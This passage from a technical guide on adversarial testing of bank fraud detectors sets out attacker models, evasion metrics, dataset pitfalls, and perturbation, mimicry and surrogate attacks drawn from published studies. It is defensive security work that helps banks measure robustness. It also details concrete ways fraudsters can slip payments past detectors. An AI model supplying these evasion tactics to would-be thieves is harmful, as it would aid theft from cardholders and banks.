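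The tester also has to estimate how much the attacker loses by making each possible change, including delay, which gives the cardholder time to notice the theft. A rough range is enough at this stage.

### Differences from attacks on image classifiers

Most research on fooling machine-learning models is about images. A typical attack starts with a picture $x$ that the classifier gets right and looks for the closest picture $x'$ that it gets wrong:

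$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

The attacker keeps the distance small so that a person looking at the picture won't notice anything odd.

Nobody looks at most payments, so a fraud doesn't need to look normal to a person. The thief can also choose the details of a purchase from scratch, so there is usually no original fraud to stay close to. Moving a purchase from Saturday night to Tuesday morning may be a large change in the data, but it is easy for the thief. A test that searches only for small changes therefore misses many of the thief's best options.

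This doesn't hold for every kind of fraud. Lunghi and colleagues also describe a study of insurance fraud in which attacks had to get past human investigators. In a payment system, people matter mainly for the payments that go to review, so a bank that reviews many payments before releasing the money should include its analysts in the test.

Image attackers can also usually practise before an attack. Boundary Attack, a well-known method, starts with an input that already fools the classifier and moves it towards the original picture, querying the classifier repeatedly. On a payment system, every query is an attempted fraud. If the search took 1,000 queries, the detector blocked half of them, and each block made a card unusable, the thief would lose 500 cards while perfecting one payment. The thief would also have made 500 successful frauds by then, so the search might have been unnecessary.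 Fraudsters have to balance using cards to learn against using them on whatever already works, which is known as the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

Aggregated features add a further difficulty because a fraudster can't set them directly, as an image attacker sets pixels. The fraudster has to find a series of payments that, combined with the card's history, produces the desired feature values. Lunghi and colleagues consider this extremely hard in general and sometimes impossible. Because fraudsters have more freedom than image attackers in some respects and less in others, success rates from image research are a poor guide to how often fraudsters would succeed.

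### How much the attacker should know

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system, because any secret might leak. They criticize reliance on secrecy as "security through obscurity". Lunghi and colleagues accept that a skilled attacker could obtain any information, for instance by deceiving an employee, but they doubt that this could happen on a large enough scale to threaten a payment system. Their attacker may know how the system constructs its features, but does not know the model's weights or the aggregated features of a particular card.

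I think the argument from scale is a good reason to hide card histories from the simulated attacker, but a weak reason to hide the model's weights. A thief has to obtain each card's history separately, while one leaked copy of the model would help against every card until the bank retrained. A better reason to hide the weights, which Lunghi and colleagues also mention, is that they change. This reason is weaker if the bank retrains only once a year, because a leak could then be useful for months.

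A bank that underestimates its attackers may leave itself open to a new method of fraud. If it overestimates them, it may accept a less accurate model for the sake of robustness, and so raise more false alarms and miss more ordinary fraud every day.

It makes sense to run both the full-knowledge test and the limited-knowledge test. With the same cards and controllable features, the best attack available to someone who knows more is at least as good as the best available to someone who knows less. A low evasion rate under full knowledge is therefore reassuring, provided the search was good enough that it was unlikely to miss an attack that exists. If the rate is high, the bank still needs the limited-knowledge test to estimate what ordinary thieves would achieve. The difference between the two results roughly measures how much the bank depends on secrecy.

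An attacker who is assumed to know everything about the model should not also be given extra powers. For example, knowing every weight in the model doesn't let an attacker change what the cardholder bought last week.

### Behaviours from MITRE's framework

A tester working alone will probably think of the frauds that the bank already catches. One source of other frauds is the Fight Fraud Framework, or F3, which the American non-profit MITRE released in April 2026. It follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how computer attackers behave. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) divides fraudsters' behaviour into seven tactics, or aims: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defence evasion, positioning, execution and monetization. Under each tactic it lists techniques, or ways of achieving that aim.

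*Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) defines two tactics that are not named in ATT&CK. Positioning is what a fraudster does after getting in to prepare for the fraud, and monetization is turning stolen assets into usable money. Blaze Infosec's *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework*, a security firm's guide, gives the example of a criminal who takes over an account through a call centre, then links other accounts to it and applies for loans. A test that begins with the final payment would leave out all of these steps.

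MITRE's researchers recommend matching each technique to an organisation's own data sources, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*. A fraud tester can go a step further and ask what the technique would change in the threat model:

| Tactic | Example | Change to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Resource development | Buying accounts | The attacker can choose an account's age, at a price |
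| Initial access | Phishing for a customer's login | The attacker may be able to read past payments, so some unknown features become known |
| Positioning | Altering account settings | The test needs the events before the payment, in order |
| Execution | Using bots to submit transfers | The attacker can make many attempts quickly, within the bank's rate limits |
| Monetization | Moving money out of a compromised account | The history of the receiving account may affect the score |

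A foreword to the framework also offers some support for simulating attackers who learn. In it, Dan Stiving, who leads work on cybercrime and fraud intelligence at JPMorganChase, writes that criminals work together to probe banks' defences and scale up as soon as they find an opening, and that an isolated problem can become a serious attack within hours. He gives no data, but he is in a good position to know. If he's right, a tester should consider letting simulated fraudsters share cards and results.

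MITRE includes a technique in F3 only if it comes from real incidents and the institution can see its effects during an incident. F3 therefore can't include evasions that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a bank would most like to find. It also doesn't give the costs or success rates of its tactics, which a simulation needs. Trifiletti says in *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language* that MITRE planned to publish data sources and mitigations in the autumn. For now, F3 is a good source of behaviours to start from, but the tester has to supply the costs and success rates.

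### Measures to fix in advance

Let $s_i = 1$ if fraud attempt $i$ goes through and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ attempts, the evasion rate is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

In the running example, 796 of 1,000 frauds get through after fraudsters with a reach of 1 adapt, so $E$ is 79.6%. Testers should also report the share that got through before anyone adapted, which was 43.1%. Some testers prefer to count only the frauds that the system would have caught without the adaptation, which gives a rate of 365 out of 569, or 64%. Either definition is fine, but testers who use different ones will get different rates for the same attack.

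A bank can always reduce evasion by flagging more payments, so comparing two systems requires measuring their recall under attack at the same false-positive rate. The tester sets each system's threshold so that it flags the same share of legitimate payments, say 1%, and then runs the attack against each. Otherwise, a system can appear to have a better model only because its threshold is lower. In the running example, lowering the threshold by 1 restored the original recall, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the model's recall under attack is still 20.4%.

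Money lost is the sum of $s_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the amount of payment $i$, less anything the bank recovers. It can rank attacks differently from the evasion rate. The attacker's average profit per attempt can give a third ranking:

$$\pi = p\,v\,a - c - b\,r.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a payment goes through, $a$ is its amount, $v$ is the share of the amount that the thief keeps after reselling the goods, $c$ is the cost of any changes made to avoid detection, $b$ is the chance of losing the card, and $r$ is the price of another one. Suppose the goods resell for half their price, a card costs €40, every declined payment costs the thief a card, and there are no other costs or recoveries. These figures are invented, as are the two attacks:

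| | Large purchases | Small purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €240 | €30 |
| Evasion rate | 20% | 90% |
| Money lost per 100 attempts | €4,800 | €2,700 |
| Cards used up per 100 attempts | 80 | 10 |
| Attacker's profit per attempt | −€8.00 | €9.50 |
| Money lost per card used up | €60 | €270 |

The large purchases cost the bank more per attempt, but the thief who makes them loses money and will presumably stop, while the thief who makes small purchases earns a profit. If each has only 100 cards to use up, the large purchases cost the bank about €6,000 in total and the small ones about €27,000. The profit figures depend on guesses about criminal prices, so it helps to report the break-even point. The large purchases become profitable if cards cost less than €30 each.

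The last measure is the number of attempts an attacker needs before evasion becomes reliable. Lunghi and colleagues report the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 frauds. This average is useful for estimating the attacker's total success, but early failures lower it and can hide how much the attacker has learned. An attacker who fails 500 times and then succeeds 90% of the time has an average success rate of 45% after 1,000 attempts.

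A tester can judge whether evasion is reliable in two stages. When the attacker reaches 80 successes in the last 100 attempts, the tester stops the attacker from learning and runs 200 more attempts on fresh cards, requiring at least 150 successes. An attack that works 80% of the time passes this second stage about 97% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time almost never does. This rule is better than requiring 16 successes in the last 20 attempts, which luck can easily produce. An attack that works 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of reaching 16 in any given set of 20, and about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in twenty separate sets.

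### A one-page example

The specification below is for the thief with stolen card numbers. Its figures are illustrative, and a bank would replace them with its own. The pass marks are a business decision, and the people responsible for fraud losses should set them before seeing any results.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | Offline copy of the rules and model together; no retraining during the attack; threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate |
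| Attacker | A group that buys card numbers online and has no malware on victims' devices |
| Aim | The most profit before the cards run out; poisoning is out of scope |
| Controllable features | Amount (at least €20), time, and choice among 200 online shops |
| Known features | Card brand and issuing country |
| Unknown features | Cardholder's earlier payments; each shop's payment count and fraud risk |
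| Knowledge of the model | Main run: the kinds of feature it uses, but not its weights or threshold. Second run: everything about the model and the aggregated features, with the same powers |
| Data | 1,000 genuine payments from another bank, without fraud labels |
| Feedback | Approval or decline at once; possible card block up to two days later; no scores |
| Cards | Separate runs with 50, 500 and 5,000; a declined card is lost |
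| Costs | €40 per card, with results also at €10 and €100; goods resell at 50% of their price |
| Behaviours from F3 | Bots that submit payments; group members share results |
| Measures | Evasion rate before and during the attack; recall under attack at a 1% false-positive rate; money lost, in total and per card; profit per attempt; attempts before reliable evasion, by the two-stage rule |
| Repetition | 20 runs for each number of cards, each with a fresh sample; report the median and the worst |
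| Pass marks, for the main run with 500 cards | Median recall under attack of at least 40%; negative median profit per attempt at €40 a card; no reliable evasion in at least 18 of the 20 runs |

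## Choosing data on which an attack means something

The specification above lets a thief choose the amount, time and shop of a purchase, then recomputes the card's and shop's histories. Most public fraud datasets can't support a test like that, so it's worth checking the data before choosing an attack.

Two of the commonly used datasets contain real card payments. *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) covers two days of European payments from September 2013, and most people download it from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The IEEE-CIS data come from a 2019 Kaggle competition and consist of online purchases supplied by Vesta, a payments company. The other datasets are synthetic. IBM researchers released simulated card payments with TabFormer, a neural network for transaction histories. PaySim imitates a mobile-money service, and the Bank Account Fraud suite imitates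 applications to open an account rather than payments. Lunghi and colleagues generated card payments with the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Transaction data simulator*. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) simulates bank customers in Australia for research on money laundering.

| Dataset | Size | Fraud share | Time stamps | Do features keep their meaning? | Can a tester recompute aggregates? | Real? |
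|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cards, 2013 | 284,807 payments | 0.172% | Seconds since the first payment | Only time and amount | No, there are no card numbers | Yes |
| IEEE-CIS | About 590,000 labelled payments | 3.5% | Seconds since an undisclosed start | Some; Vesta masked most | No, Vesta didn't publish the formulas | Yes |
| TabFormer | About 24 million payments | 0.1% | Date and minute | Yes | Yes | No |
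| PaySim | About 6.4 million payments | 0.13% | Hour | Yes | In principle, but histories are very short | No, but fitted to real logs |
| Bank Account Fraud | Six sets of 1 million applications | About 1% | Month | Yes | No, there are no customer histories | No, but generated from real applications |
| Handbook generator | 1,754,155 payments in the Handbook's run | 0.8% | Second | Yes | Yes | No |
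| AMLNet | 1,090,173 payments | 0.16% (laundering) | Date and time | Yes | Probably, since payments link named accounts | No, but uses national statistics |

None of the seven public datasets combines real payments, meaningful features and aggregates a tester can recompute. A bank's own logs have all three, so a bank should normally test on its own logs and use public data mainly to debug its attack code.

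A dataset's size can also mislead. *Hybrid LSTM-Graph Neural Framework for Robust Financial Fraud Detection and Adversarial Resilience* (Ali, 2026), a student's preprint, counts about 9.07 million accounts in PaySim. With 6.4 million payments, each involving two accounts, the average account appears only 1.4 times, so a thirty-day spending average would mean very little. The European data have plenty of payments but only 492 frauds. If a tester holds out a fifth of the frauds, a measured evasion rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

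### Features that nobody can act on

To protect confidentiality, the publishers of the European data applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with weighted sums of them:

$$V_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,(x_k - \mu_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is an original feature, $\mu_k$ is its average, and $w_{jk}$ is its weight in component $V_j$. If a thief moves a purchase from night to day, one $x_k$ changes, and many of the 28 components may change with it. No known change to a purchase would lower $V_{14}$ and leave the other components alone, because the publishers released neither the weights nor the original features.

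Lunghi and colleagues assigned these components at random to the controllable, known and unknown groups. They acknowledge that the assignment has no real meaning, and they used it to study how an attack's success depends on the number of features in each group. Random assignment is reasonable for that purpose, but a bank can't use the resulting evasion rates to judge what a thief could do.

Even the amount, which PCA didn't transform, isn't safe to edit on its own. Some of the hidden features may be spending averages that include the current payment and would need to change with it.

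### One changed amount

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* lists the first five payments of a simulated customer. Suppose a tester turns the second into a thief's purchase by raising its amount from 77.34 to 210. (The simulator doesn't specify a currency.) The averages change as follows:

| Payment | Amount | One-day average | Seven-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April, 07:19 | 123.59 | 123.59 | 123.59 |
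| 1 April, 18:00 | 77.34 → 210.00 | 100.47 → 166.80 | 100.47 → 166.80 |
| 1 April, 19:02 | 46.51 | 82.48 → 126.70 | 82.48 → 126.70 |
| 2 April, 08:51 | 54.72 | 59.52 → 103.74 | 75.54 → 108.71 |
| 2 April, 14:05 | 63.30 | 60.47 → 93.63 | 73.09 → 99.62 |

Each average rises by 132.66 divided by the number of payments in its window. The one-day average stays higher until 18:00 on 2 April, and the thirty-day average until 1 May.

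A tester who edited only the amount would leave the second payment with a count of 2 and an average of 100.47. The two payments would then have to total 200.93, and since one of them is 210, the other would be −9.07. No series of purchases could produce this record, so it doesn't matter whether the detector flags it.

The last three payments are the cardholder's, and their scores may change too. If the bank flags one and calls the cardholder, it may discover the theft. A test that scores only the thief's payment would miss this.

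Moving a purchase to another hour can change the night and weekend features and the order of payments. Moving it to another shop changes both shops' payment counts and fraud risk, but only a week later. The Handbook's code leaves the latest seven days out of these measures to allow for late labels. It also assumes the bank learns of every fraud within those seven days, so a tester should count only the frauds the bank would have found. Splitting a purchase requires a separate decision on each piece, with the earlier pieces already in the card's history. The card's issuing country and the cardholder's earlier payments must stay unchanged.

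Before an attack, it's worth checking that the feature code reproduces the stored values when run on the unedited log. If it doesn't, some of the score changes during the attack will come from the code.

### Balanced classes

Because fraud is rare, researchers often discard legitimate payments until the two classes are equal. Lunghi and colleagues did this with all their datasets, since class balance doesn't directly affect their attack. It does affect how good the detector looks. On the generator's data, their random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had a recall $r$ of 82% and a precision $p$ of 95%. With equal classes, the false-positive rate is

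$$\text{FPR} = r\,\frac{1-p}{p} = 0.82 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 4.3\%.$$

In the running example of a million payments, the same detector would catch 820 frauds and raise about 43,000 false alerts, for a precision of 1.9%.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the alert threshold would be higher, so the attack on the balanced data may understate how many frauds would go undetected.

Discarding legitimate payments at random doesn't bias the false-positive rate, so a tester could still set the alert threshold to give a rate of 1% if enough legitimate payments remain. If the tester kept only 492 from the European data to match the number of frauds, 1% would be about five payments, too few to set the threshold reliably.

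### Frauds that follow their author's rules

The Handbook's simulator creates fraud in three ways. It marks every payment above 220 as fraud, which the Handbook describes as an easy check and not a real-world scenario. Each day it picks two terminals and marks all their payments over the next 28 days as fraud. It also picks three customers each day, multiplies the amounts of a third of their payments over the next 14 days by five, and marks those payments as fraud.

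Under the first rule, an attacker who lowers a payment from 225 to 219 may get past the detector, but the simulator would no longer label the payment as fraud. The tester therefore has to label it as fraud and keep that label through every edit.

The terminal rule produces 62% of the frauds in the Handbook's run without altering the payments. A detector can recognise these frauds only from earlier ones at the same terminal, whose labels arrive about a week late. For roughly the first quarter of the 28 days, they therefore look just like legitimate payments, which probably limits recall to about 85% unless the detector also flags many ordinary payments. Lunghi and colleagues' detectors came close to this limit, at 81–82%, though their run may have used other settings. A tester shouldn't count these unrecognisable frauds as successes for an adaptive attacker, because they get through without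 any adaptation.

AMLNet has the same problem with structuring. In the simplest version, a launderer splits a sum into nearly equal parts, each below \$9,500. The most sophisticated version puts one or two payments between \$8,500 and \$9,900 and varies the rest. A search just under the reporting threshold will find laundering there because the program put it there. Huda and colleagues' detector reached a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.97 on AMLNet's own test data, but this mostly shows that it can recover the program's rules. Their procedure also adjusts the simulated behaviour until overall measures, including detection rates, match chosen targets, so a good detection rate is partly a design choice.

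The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* gives some direct evidence that simulated patterns differ from real ones. A small decision tree trained on actual card payments learned different rules from one trained on the simulator's output.

### Letting the data respond

Even when a record is edited correctly, the dataset is fixed, so the payments after the edited one stay the same. In the Handbook's real data, each compromised card had about three frauds a day. If a new detector had blocked the first, the thief might have tried a smaller amount or switched to another card, and the second and third frauds might never have happened. But a held-out test scores all three as recorded.

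A closed-loop simulation generates each payment only after the detector has ruled on the previous one. The simulated thief chooses a purchase, the system computes its features, and the detector approves or declines it. The simulation then updates the card's history and any block on the card, and gives the thief whatever information a real thief would learn. The thief uses this to choose the next purchase. The loop can also include customers who fail a challenge or give up after a decline, so testers can count the harm to them.

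This approach requires more assumptions, because someone has to specify how quickly the bank blocks a card and how everyone responds. A bank can make fewer assumptions by replaying its recorded legitimate payments as background and simulating only the thieves and its own responses. AMLNet's feedback loop is slower, because human experts review the detection results and revise the launderers' rules between runs. Its published dataset is fixed, so anyone who downloads it has to build the launderers' response to detection themselves.

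### Inferring strategies from recorded payments

A closed loop also needs a believable thief, and a tester who invents one faces the same problem as the author of a simulator. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the thief's strategy from data instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded actions and looks for a reward that would explain them.

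The PaySeqGen method treats fraud as a series of choices of card, device, payment context, amount and waiting time. Before each choice, the simulated fraudster sees the earlier payments and whether they succeeded, then picks from 64 candidates. Of these, 48 reproduce changes that recorded fraudsters made between payments in similar circumstances, and the other 16 combine the choices more freely. A fixed program adapted from the company's risk-control system determines whether each payment succeeds.

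The reward is a weighted sum of behavioural features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a)$, where $s$ is the history and $a$ the next payment. One feature records whether the fraudster switched cards but kept the same device after a rejection for risk. If $\mu^E$ is the average of the features in the recorded payments and $\mu^\pi$ their average in the generated ones, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\mu^E - \mu^\pi - \lambda\theta),$$

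with a cap on each weight. Suppose recorded fraudsters switched cards in this way 30% of the time and simulated ones only 20%. With the paper's step size, $\eta = 0.03$, the weight rises by 0.003 before the penalty $\lambda\theta$. The simulated fraudster then learns to earn more of the new reward, and the two steps repeat.

He and colleagues used 26.28 million payment events from about 1.29 million users of Ant International, a payments company where several of them work. They added generated frauds to the training data of four detectors and measured recall among the 2% of payments with the highest scores. For the company's own detector, recall rose by 1.62 percentage points. Repeating real frauds instead raised it by 1.09 points, so the new behaviour in the generated frauds added about half a point. Recall rose by 4.56 points for a detector based on links between payments, but fell by 1.61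 points for TabFormer and by 0.05 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model.

The paper also reports a 30-day live comparison on two production detectors. Recall rose from 40.66% to 43.85% on one and from 41.79% to 44.63% on the other. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented \$9,738 in losses, or about \$25 per payment. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

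The learned reward also led analysts to a pattern in which a fraudster tries several cards at one amount, fails, and tries again at a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 35 of 885 fraudulent sequences and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones. The difference is large, but over a third of all the sequences in this data were fraudulent. If only one in a thousand were fraudulent, about 1.6% of the rule's matches would be fraud.

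PaySeqGen has several limits as an attacker. It learns from frauds that the company labelled, so it can't learn from a trick that nobody noticed. Some earlier payments in a recorded sequence may be the victim's own. Only 18% of real sequences had a generated sequence close to them, compared with 24% for a simpler method that copied recorded choices. PaySeqGen also needs data on declined attempts, which public datasets often lack. On one public dataset without payment outcomes, adding the generated frauds lowered the AUC of the company's type of detector by 2.5 points.

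The more basic limit is that PaySeqGen rewards resemblance to past fraudsters, not profit or evasion, and the program that supplies its outcomes never changes. He and colleagues measured whether its frauds help to train a detector, which doesn't show how many would get past one. In a different experiment, a tester could connect the reconstructed fraudster to the detector under test and reward it for profit.

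## Tests with attackers who prepare in advance

The easiest attackers to simulate prepare all their frauds beforehand, submit each one once, and never use the outcome to plan the next. A tester can run these frauds offline against a copy of the detector.

Attackers commonly prepare a fraud in one of two ways. In a perturbation attack, they start with a fraud that the detector would flag and change it until the detector would accept it. In a mimicry attack, they build frauds that resemble genuine payments. Both attacks require a way to predict the risk score. A fully informed attacker can use the detector itself, while anyone else has to use a surrogate model.

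### Changing a known fraud

Let $z$ be the details of a planned fraud, $h$ the history of the card and shop, and $\phi(z,h)$ the features that the system computes from them. If $S$ is the risk score and $t$ the alert threshold, the attacker looks for the cheapest altered payment $z'$ that gets through:

$$\min_{z'}\; c(z,z') \quad\text{such that}\quad S(\phi(z',h)) \le t \;\text{ and }\; z' \in V.$$

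Here $c$ is the cost of the change and $V$ is the set of payments the thief could make. For the thief in the one-page specification, $V$ contains every permitted combination of amount, time and shop. The attack assumes that the attacker can calculate or estimate $S$, and that the altered payment is still a fraud worth committing. If it succeeds, the tester gets a list of low-cost changes that defeat the detector. If most of them alter the same feature, developers know where to look first.

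Sometimes nobody can put a price on a change. The tester can then give the attacker a fixed budget of changes and see how far the score falls. Guo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, did this with the detector then in use at Taobao, a very large Chinese shopping site. The frauds were fake purchases, which dishonest sellers commission to push their products up the rankings, so no cards were stolen. Among the detector's inputs was the number of times the buyer had interacted with each category of goods in the past month, for example by putting something in the basket. Fake buyers can easily add interactions with a script, so the attack only allowed additions. With $x_i$ as the count for category $i$, $f$ as the fraud score and $q$ as the budget, the problem is

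$$\min_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta) \quad\text{such that}\quad \delta_i \in \{0,1,2,\dots\} \;\text{ and }\; \sum_i \delta_i \le q.$$

The budget is easy to interpret because each unit of $q$ is one action that somebody has to perform. Unlike a thief with a stolen card number, the fraudsters also control the accounts whose histories they change.

The test data were 300,000 transactions from the last five days of a 30-day period, with about one fraud for every 30 genuine purchases. Average precision was 0.892 before the attack. It fell to 0.434 when the attacker could add 20 interactions to each fraud and to 0.238 with 30. Under a different kind of budget, in which repeated visits to the same category counted for more, it fell as low as 0.205.

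At the alert threshold that Guo and colleagues would use in practice, 20 extra interactions were enough to avoid an alert in 84.9% of cases if the account had no recorded interactions, and in 54.1% if it had some. Accounts with recorded interactions averaged 377, so 20 more was an increase of only about 5%. Part of the difference may arise because the detector uses the logarithm of $x_i+1$ as its input, so the first interaction in a category changes the input about 70 times as much as the 101st.

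Average precision fell much further here than AUC did in the running example. The fraudsters in that example stopped just under the threshold, but these attackers lowered each score as far as the budget allowed.

### Keeping the changes possible

General-purpose attack software has no built-in rules for valid payment data, so it can produce records that couldn't exist. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted three attacks from image research to German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications. They treated the rejected applicants as fraudsters who wanted to be accepted. In one attack, 87% of the values were impossible for their field, such as a fraction where only yes or no was valid. The researchers then corrected impossible values during the search and locked four fields, including the applicant's age and credit history. All three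 attacks still succeeded every time against a model that had correctly flagged 82 risky applications in its test data.

In one case, changing only the entry for the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the alert threshold of 0.192. A lender could presumably check that entry against its own records or another bank's, so whether it belongs in $V$ is a question for the people who process loans. Their answer could change the measured success rate considerably.

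Fields also have to agree with one another. A loan's monthly payment, for instance, depends on its amount, interest rate and length. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, built a public benchmark for attacks that respect such relationships. Their attack combines a search that follows the model's gradient (the direction in which the output changes fastest) with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate records. On about 1.2 million loan applications, with nine relationships to preserve, five kinds of neural network had similar accuracy in ordinary testing but not under attack:

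| Neural network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% |

Of the five networks, the one with the lowest ordinary accuracy was by far the most robust, so a bank choosing among them on held-out results would have rejected it. With ordinary training, a model's robustness to attacks that ignored the relationships was also unrelated to its robustness to attacks that respected them, so a tester can't assume that a ranking from the first, easier kind of attack will hold for the second.

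TabularBench covers botnets, loans, malware, phishing and intensive care, but not payment fraud. It also tests only neural networks, although many fraud detectors use decision trees. A bank can reuse the benchmark's method, but the published results don't apply to the bank's own fraud detector.

Newer studies don't necessarily use more realistic changes. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of its inputs, using the European card data from 2013, which has 28 anonymised components. They moved every input by 2.2 in whichever direction lowered the score, and recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. In the example they print, the amount drops from 19.73 to 17.53 and the payment happens 2.2 seconds later, which any thief could manage. But all 28 components also move by 2.2, and no known change to a purchase would do that.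 The experiment shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs, but not that a thief could exploit that sensitivity.

### When the attack fails

An attack may fail only because the search was poor. When Cartella and colleagues ran the standard attack software without changes, all three attacks had a success rate of 0%. The software stopped searching as soon as a score fell below 0.5, but the model flagged everything that scored above 0.192. Giving the software the right threshold raised the success rate to 100%, with no change to the model.

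The Taobao experiments had a less obvious version of this problem. With a budget of 30 interactions, a quick attack that chose all its additions in one step lowered average precision only to 0.787, while the best search lowered it to 0.238. A tester who had run only the quick attack might have concluded that the detector was fairly safe.

*Foe for Fraud* also contains a suspicious result. As Fok and colleagues allowed larger changes, recall fell to 0.56 and then stayed there. They suggest that very large changes may make frauds unrealistic, or take them so far past the model's boundary that further changes have no effect. Neither explanation works for a logistic regression. Its score depends only on $w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ contains the weights, and moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score gives

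$$w\cdot x' + b = w\cdot x + b - \epsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The right side falls without limit as $\epsilon$ grows, so every fraud should eventually get through. Rounding may explain why 56% are still caught. The attack gets its direction from the gradient, which is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated probability of fraud. If $p$ is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the fraud unchanged. In that case, the 56% would be the most blatant frauds, and a slightly better attack would get them through too.

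It therefore helps to plot the success rate against the size of the change, check that the curve makes sense, and try at least one other search method. A single payment may not need a clever search. The thief in the one-page specification can choose amounts from €20 to €500 in steps of €10, any hour of the week and any of 200 shops, which gives 49 × 168 × 200 = 1,646,400 possible payments. A tester can score all of them, so if no successful payment is found, there isn't one on that grid. Sequences of payments have far too many combinations for this.

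### Copying the customer

In the simplest mimicry attack, the thief picks genuine payments at random and copies whatever features they can control. Lunghi and colleagues use this kind of attack as a baseline for attackers who learn, which the next section covers. A more ambitious attacker tries to steal as much as possible while staying within one customer's habits.

Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, tested BankSealer against attackers who prepare in advance. BankSealer ranks online transfers by risk so that a bank's analysts can check the riskiest first. One part of the system measures how unusual a transfer is for the customer and multiplies this by the amount. Another part, the temporal profile, looks for customers whose monthly amount transferred, or daily or monthly number of transfers, is more than one standard deviation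 above their usual average.

The simulated attacker has malware on the customer's computer, knows how BankSealer works, and can see past transfers. Only the amount and time of each fraud are open to choice. If $M$ is the set of fraudulent transfers and $a_p$ the amount of transfer $p$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{M}\; \sum_{p \in M} a_p \quad\text{such that}\quad S(p) \le s^*, \quad \sum_{p \in M} a_p \le \mu_a + \sigma_a,$$

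with similar limits on the number of transfers per day and per month. Here $s^*$ is the highest risk score that the attacker will accept, and $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the average and standard deviation of the customer's monthly total.

Suppose a customer sends €1,200 in an average month, with a standard deviation of €500. The limit is the mean plus one standard deviation, or €1,700. The published constraint adds up only the frauds, but the customer's own transfers count towards the same limit, which leaves €500 for the thief in an average month. A standard deviation of €2,000 would leave €2,000. An average over regular and irregular customers could hide this difference, so it's worth reporting their losses separately.

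Carminati and colleagues built customer profiles from seven months of transfers at a large Italian bank and added simulated frauds to the eighth month. The bank knew of no frauds in the data. Its analysts could check between 1% and 5% of transactions. For customers with enough history, the riskiest 1% of transfers contained 70–81% of a mixture of ordinary simulated frauds, but only 19–20% of the mimicry frauds. The riskiest 5% contained all the mimicry frauds, so whether the attack succeeds depends on how many analysts the bank employs. When the test included customers with little history, the riskiest 1% contained only 5–8% of the mimicry frauds, and the analysts would have had to check the riskiest 11% to find them all.

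The attackers had tried to place their frauds in the lower half of the ranking, or at least outside the top quarter. But for customers with enough history, every fraud ranked in the top 5%, so the attackers must have predicted the risk scores badly. Carminati and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the attackers had too little data, since they built their copies of the customers' profiles from a month of transfers at a time.

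The attackers did much better against the temporal profile, which barely distinguished their frauds from genuine transfers. This is unsurprising because three of the four constraints came directly from that profile's limits. BankSealer's final ranking alone would not have shown that the temporal profile had almost stopped working.

A detector that mimicry fools probably relies too much on things a thief can copy, while one that still catches the fraud may be using something the thief can't change. Of the ordinary simulated frauds in which malware redirected a genuine transfer, BankSealer's top 1% contained 81% of those sent abroad but only 45% of those sent within the country. Much of its success apparently depended on where the money went, and a thief who received the money in a domestic account would avoid that signal.

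### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker without access to the detector can train a surrogate $\hat S$ with an alert threshold $\hat t$, and submit only frauds that satisfy

$$\hat S(z') \le \hat t - m.$$

The margin $m$ allows for differences between the surrogate and the real detector. The tester then measures how many of these frauds also get past the real detector, or "transfer". The attack relies on the attacker having suitable training data and on the two models making similar mistakes. If many frauds transfer, keeping the model secret gives the bank little protection.

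Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, used two sets of transfers from the same bank, each with about half a million transfers. They trained six detectors on the later set. In the basic attack, the attacker knew nothing about the detector and trained a random forest on the earlier set as a substitute. For each victim, the attacker used the previous month's transfers to choose times for new transfers of a fixed size. The simulation computed the aggregated features from these transfers, so it couldn't produce impossible records. The attacker then discarded any transfer that the random forest flagged.

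Attackers followed one of three plans for each victim: 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. The bank flagged the riskiest 1% of transactions. Each cell with three figures gives the plans in that order:

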